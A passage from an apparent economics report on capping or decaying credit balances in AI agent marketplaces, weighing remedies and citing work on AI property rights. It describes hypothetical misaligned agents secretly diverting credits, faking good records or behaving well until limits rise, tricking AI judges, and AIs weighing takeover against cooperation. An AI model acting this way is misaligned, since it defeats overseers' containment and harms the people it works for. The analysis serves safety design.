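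| Missed trades | Buyers run out and sellers fill up | Buyers run out when credits lapse | Small for fast traders, larger for slow ones |
| Saving | No loss below the cap, total loss above it | No loss before the deadline, total loss after it | Grows with time, reaching 46% in a year at 5% a month |
| Forced spending | Strong, but only near the cap | Strong whenever credits are about to lapse | Weak, because it stops only small gains from waiting |
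| Learning from good forecasters | Permanent limit on their influence | Winnings that lapse before the next bet stop counting | None without reissue; with equal reissue, larger when bets are rare |

A cap removes only the credits above a limit, while decay shrinks the whole balance over time. An agent that holds 19,000 credits for a year loses nothing under a 20,000 cap but about 8,700 at 5% monthly decay. If an agent with an empty account receives 120,000 credits and spends them the next day, it loses 100,000 under the cap and only about 200 under decay. Remedies for a cap therefore need to let some balances grow larger, while remedies for decay need to let some last longer. The figures below for each remedy's effects are calculations.

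### Charging only balances above a baseline

Mirage taxed only savings above each project's baseline. An agent economy could likewise exempt the first 20,000 credits in every account from 5% monthly decay. For an agent with more than that, the rule becomes:

next balance = balance − 5% × (balance − 20,000) + income − spending

This removes the cost of holding a modest reserve, so agents would miss fewer trades. It helps less with large projects. The agent saving 10,000 a month towards 120,000 gets there in 16 months rather than 18, and loses about 37,500 credits to decay rather than 59,400.

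The incentive to move savings elsewhere falls mostly for agents just above the baseline. An agent with 25,000 credits would pay 250 a month instead of 1,250, which may be too little to justify the trouble of moving them. An agent with 200,000 would still pay 9,000 a month, and each extra credit it saved would decay as fast as before.

The exemption also gives principals a reason to split balances across agents, which plain decay does not. A principal with ten agents could shelter 200,000 credits by putting 20,000 in each account. To prevent this, the operator would have to apply the baseline to principals rather than agents, which would require reliable identity checks.

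In a capped economy, the same formula could replace the cap with a charge on the excess. A seller with 20,000 credits could accept a payment of 10,000 and lose 500 a month until it spent the money, instead of losing the whole payment. Few sellers would turn away work, and a good forecaster could keep its winnings long enough to bet them. But the operator could no longer guarantee that the economy never holds more than N × B. An agent saving 10,000 a month could build up almost 220,000 credits, about 11 times the old cap.

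### Locked project accounts

A locked account holds credits for one approved purchase and pays only the named supplier. If the operator exempts it from decay, the 120,000-credit project takes 12 months instead of 18. Under a 20,000-credit cap, one agent could never pay for the project alone. Exempting the locked account from the cap lets the agent pay for it in 12 months, but the account ends up holding six times the cap.

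The agent cannot use locked credits to cover an unexpected bill, so locking credits does not reduce missed trades. It does greatly reduce leak pressure for agents saving for a known purchase, because a dollar account would not let them buy it any sooner. Agents that want savings they can use for anything would still prefer dollars.

The amount of value the exemption restores depends on how many accounts the operator approves. With 100 participants and a 20,000-credit cap, ordinary accounts can hold at most 2 million credits in total. Ten project accounts could add 1.2 million.

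The operator also needs a rule for cancelled projects. If an agent can cancel for free, it can invent a project to avoid decay and use the account as ordinary savings. To prevent this, the operator would have to charge every agent that cancels, even for honest reasons, the amount decay would have taken. That is 26% of credits locked for six months and 46% of credits locked for a year.

Under a cap, the supplier can't receive the full 120,000 at once either, so the operator must exempt suppliers as well or have buyers pay in smaller amounts.

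### Releasing payment by milestone

Suppose the buyer and supplier divide the work into 12 stages of 10,000 credits. Before each stage, the buyer locks only that stage's payment. A contract releases it when the work passes a check, and the supplier can spend it before the next payment arrives. Neither side needs to hold more than the cap, and the supplier risks at most one unpaid stage. Where the work divides easily, this removes the financing loss and the reason it gives agents to leave, and it lets almost no extra value build up.

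Checking the work is the difficult part. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an ordinary smart contract can't judge the quality of complicated work. They suggest giving the work and the contract's terms to an AI judge, which would decide whether the work passes or fails. The contract could also limit the computing used or forbid access to certain data.

Splitting a job into more stages reduces what the buyer loses when the judge wrongly passes one, but it also gives the judge more chances to wrongly fail one. With 12 stages, passing a worthless stage loses the buyer 10,000 credits rather than 120,000. But if the judge wrongly fails 5% of good stages, there is a 46% chance that at least one of the 12 will stall. Suppliers also gain by tricking the judge, so Tomašev and colleagues want independent bodies to provide judges and test them strictly for resistance to manipulation.

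### Public money for shared projects

The operator or a public body could pay for large projects, so that no participant needs a large balance. The "mission economies" described by Tomašev and colleagues could work this way in a market that limits balances. A public process would choose the goal, agents would compete to do parts of the work, and software would check the results and pay for them. Tomašev and colleagues expect governments and international bodies to take an active part in the largest missions.

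Decay could fund large projects. If 100 participants hold an average of 5,000 credits, a 5% monthly charge raises 25,000 credits, enough for a 120,000-credit project about every five months. The credits would return to circulation as payment for the work.

The fund is most useful for projects that benefit everyone, such as an open dataset, because nobody can free ride by refusing to contribute. It does little for an agent that wants a private tool. It may also increase leak pressure, because the average participant now loses 250 credits a month that equal reissue would have returned. Value is stored only in the fund, but the fund is a single large target.

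Missions also have a mixed record among people. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that they have yet to bear fruit in many areas, and cite five criticisms that Kirchherr and other researchers made in 2023:

- Planners reduce complicated problems to simple goals.
- They rely too much on control from the top.
- They hear from too narrow a range of people.
- They favour particular technologies or firms over others that might work better.
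- Progress on one goal can damage another, as when an environmental policy holds back growth in poorer countries.

Agents may also find ways to collect a reward without advancing the mission. Tomašev and colleagues recommend small pilots with specific goals, such as managing a university campus's energy grid or a city's autonomous delivery vehicles.

### Limits that rise with a good record

An operator could start every agent with a low cap and raise it as the agent proves reliable. Tomašev and colleagues describe records that would make this practical. After a successful sale, a marketplace would give the seller a signed digital credential. Anyone who trusted the marketplace could check the signature, and a regulator could revoke the credential if the agent broke the rules.

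If the cap starts at 20,000 credits and doubles after every six months of good conduct, an agent saving 10,000 a month would repeatedly reach the cap and have to wait for the next increase. It would need about 22 months to save for its first 120,000-credit project. The cap would by then exceed 120,000, so the agent could save for a second project of that size in 12 months.

Higher limits for proven agents also make prices more accurate. In the earlier betting market, a 20-credit cap on the best forecaster kept the price at or below 56%, when the correct probability was 80%. Raising that forecaster's cap to 50 of the 100 credits would let the price reach 65%. A new agent with excellent information would still have little influence on the price.

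This remedy gives successful agents less reason to leave, especially if other markets don't recognise their records. However, Tomašev and colleagues want agents to have identities they can carry between platforms, and an agent with a portable record can leave without starting again.

Raising an account's cap as it builds a record of good conduct lets accounts hold more value in total than any of the other remedies. If half of 100 participants reached a cap of 160,000 while the rest stayed at 20,000, ordinary accounts could together hold 9 million credits instead of 2 million. A principal could fake a record by having its agents buy from one another. Some x402 wallets already pay themselves, so a count of sales would be poor evidence of good conduct. An agent with harmful plans could also behave well until its cap was high enough to carry them out.

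### Returning decayed credits

Equal reissue helps agents with small balances. In the example above, it would give each participant 250 credits a month, which an agent with an empty account could use to resume work.

Reissuing decayed credits keeps the total number of credits constant, but every agent's balance still decays, so our saver would still need 18 months to reach 120,000. Reissue also doesn't restore the reason to save or reduce the pressure on savings to leak, and it takes influence from good forecasters. However, it weakens containment only slightly.

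The operator could return the decayed credits in proportion to balances, but then every agent would get back exactly what it lost and the decay would have no effect. It could also pay them into approved project accounts. That would help with financing, but someone would have to choose the projects.

### Who decides what counts as a project

An operator can enforce a cap or a decay rate with simple arithmetic. Most of these remedies also require someone to judge whether a project is genuine, a stage is finished or a record has been falsified. Each exemption therefore makes containment depend on whoever makes that judgment instead of on the balance limit.

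Suppose an operator caps each of 1,000 participants at 20,000 credits and approves 100 project accounts of 120,000 credits each, five of them by mistake. Those five accounts hold 600,000 credits, or 3% of the 20 million that ordinary accounts could hold. That is a small problem if the mistakes are unrelated. But a group trying to gather power would apply repeatedly, and if it obtained all five accounts, it would hold 30 times the cap for one participant.

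Clear criteria for project accounts make it easier for agents to qualify dishonestly. *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends hiding some of the thresholds that trigger an investigation, because advanced agents would otherwise learn to stay just below them. But hiding the criteria for project accounts would also keep honest applicants from knowing what qualifies.

The people or programs in charge may also stop being impartial. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful human interests or a group of agents could capture a market's central controls and disable them or use them as weapons. A captured approver could exempt its allies from the limit and refuse exemptions to their rivals, so the limit would protect the concentration of power it was meant to prevent.

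A fixed pool of exempt credits would reduce the damage. If project accounts could never hold more than 600,000 credits in total, the pool would have room for five accounts at a time. A wrong approval would take a place from a better project instead of making the economy larger. The operator would keep a firm limit on total value, though some good projects would have to wait.

### When small reserves are the aim

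This report has so far treated these losses as drawbacks, but an operator may want some of them if it is worried about misaligned agents, which pursue goals their principals or designers don't want. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) summarises a common argument in AI safety that capable systems will tend to acquire resources because resources help with almost any goal. Suppose an agent secretly diverts 1,000 credits a month. Without a cap or decay, it would have 60,000 after five years, but with 5% monthly decay it would never reach 20,000.

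Every remedy that helps an honest saver could also help this agent. Both want to have a large sum later, and their accounts may look the same until they spend it.

Limits on credits are an indirect way to make an agent plan less far ahead. Decay discourages saving credits but doesn't change the agent's goals, so an agent that wants something five years from now can still stockpile computing power, build up favours or open an outside account. Training an agent to care only about its current task would be more direct.

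Short horizons also conflict with another aim of *Distributional AGI Safety*. Tomašev and colleagues want markets to reward profit and speed but also safe conduct, including "valuing long-term, stable outcomes over short-term gains". They don't say how a market would do this, but one way would be to hold back part of a supplier's pay until it is clear that the work has lasted.

Suppose a job pays 60 credits on delivery and 40 a year later if the work still holds up. A careless job costs the supplier 50 credits and fails within the year, while a careful one costs 80 and lasts. The careless job makes a profit of 10 credits and the careful one makes 20, so the supplier does careful work. If the held-back credits decay by 5% a month, only about 22 of the 40 remain after a year. The careful job then makes a profit of less than 2 credits, so the supplier does careless work.

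The operator could exempt held-back pay from decay, as with a project account. It could also reward lasting work with reputation instead of credits. That would add nothing to balances, although a good reputation leads to higher earnings later.

### Whether lasting property makes AIs cooperate

A more fundamental objection to short horizons is that an AI with a stake in the future has a reason not to ruin it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue this with a simple game between humans and AIs that have their own goals. If both sides attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, even though both would do better if neither did.

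Salib and Goldstein then let the two sides trade. Each side earns 3 per trade, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each has earned more than the 5,000 it could get from a surprise attack. The result holds only if neither side knows which trade will be the last and courts enforce contracts. AIs must also be able to own property, including money, because otherwise someone could take what they earned.

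This model leaves out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than earlier ones. Including it can overturn the result, although Salib and Goldstein say it would generally just require more trades. If each trade is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before, the total can never exceed 3 divided by that fraction. When the drop is more than 0.06% per trade, the total never reaches 5,000.

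Decay would have the same effect on an AI that saved everything for a distant goal. With 5% monthly decay and one trade a day, its savings would never exceed about 1,760. At a thousand trades a month, the ceiling would be about 58,500, and peace would still have the higher payoff. An AI that spent its earnings immediately would lose almost nothing to decay. Salib and Goldstein chose their payoffs only for illustration, so these thresholds aren't forecasts.

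Decay also makes ordinary theft inside the market less attractive. An agent that stole 120,000 credits would have about 65,000 left after a year, while an agent with a steady income would keep receiving new credits. Decay doesn't deter a thief who can move the credits out of the market or seize control of the system that applies the charge. It may also weaken an AI's reason not to overthrow the market.

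Salib and Goldstein cite some evidence from people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The trial suggests that owning assets can change how people see a conflict, but people have many motives that an AI may lack.

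In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi gives a different reason for AIs to respect property. The other American states could change the law and seize Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of wealth. He argues that they don't because once seizure becomes normal, everyone fears being next. AIs with property of their own would have the same fear. By this argument, an AI whose balance is capped at 20,000 credits has less reason to respect property, because it has little of its own to lose.

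But AIs might respect one another's property and still take ours. Slaveholding American states protected the property of free citizens for generations while denying enslaved people any rights.

*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AIs own their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computing power they need to exist. It argues that this security would make a violent takeover an inefficient strategy. An AI could own its weights and computing power and still face a cap on the credits it holds for trading.

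Thompson gives another reason to want patient AIs. Suppose people produce 100 units a year and stop if an AI takes everything. An AI that takes 40 a year has more by the third year than one that takes all 100 in the first. It will choose the smaller share if it values each year at more than 60% of the year before. In Thompson's model, the worst outcome requires an AI that people can't punish, can't escape and can't count on to think ahead. This is a case against training powerful AIs to be short-sighted, though living under an AI that takes 40% of everything would still not be good.

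The most direct objection to giving AIs lasting property, which Salib and Goldstein take seriously, is that AIs could use it to become so powerful that they no longer need to cooperate. In one of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peace that gives them more. If an AI were 95% sure of winning and the war would destroy only 1%, it could expect 94%, and humans could offer it little more to keep the peace. The argument for lasting property also fails if AIs no longer gain anything from human work. In *44*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) asked about a side that knew it could win, and Salib agreed that the original dilemma would no longer apply.

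Salib and Goldstein would limit what AIs can do with their wealth. The law could forbid AIs to improve their own abilities without human oversight, or to invest in weapons or political influence. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped an AI gain power, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. Unlike a cap, such rules would allow large savings for harmless projects. But someone would have to monitor what AIs bought and judge what it was for, as with project accounts.

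The argument about cooperation has little force for today's agents. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would make hardly any difference to the behaviour of AIs that humans can easily control. Also, the credits in an agent's account belong to its principal. As Salib told Filan, a company that emptied its own model's wallet would only be taking coins the law already treats as the company's. Raising a cap would therefore give the principal more money to use but wouldn't give the AI property it could expect to keep.
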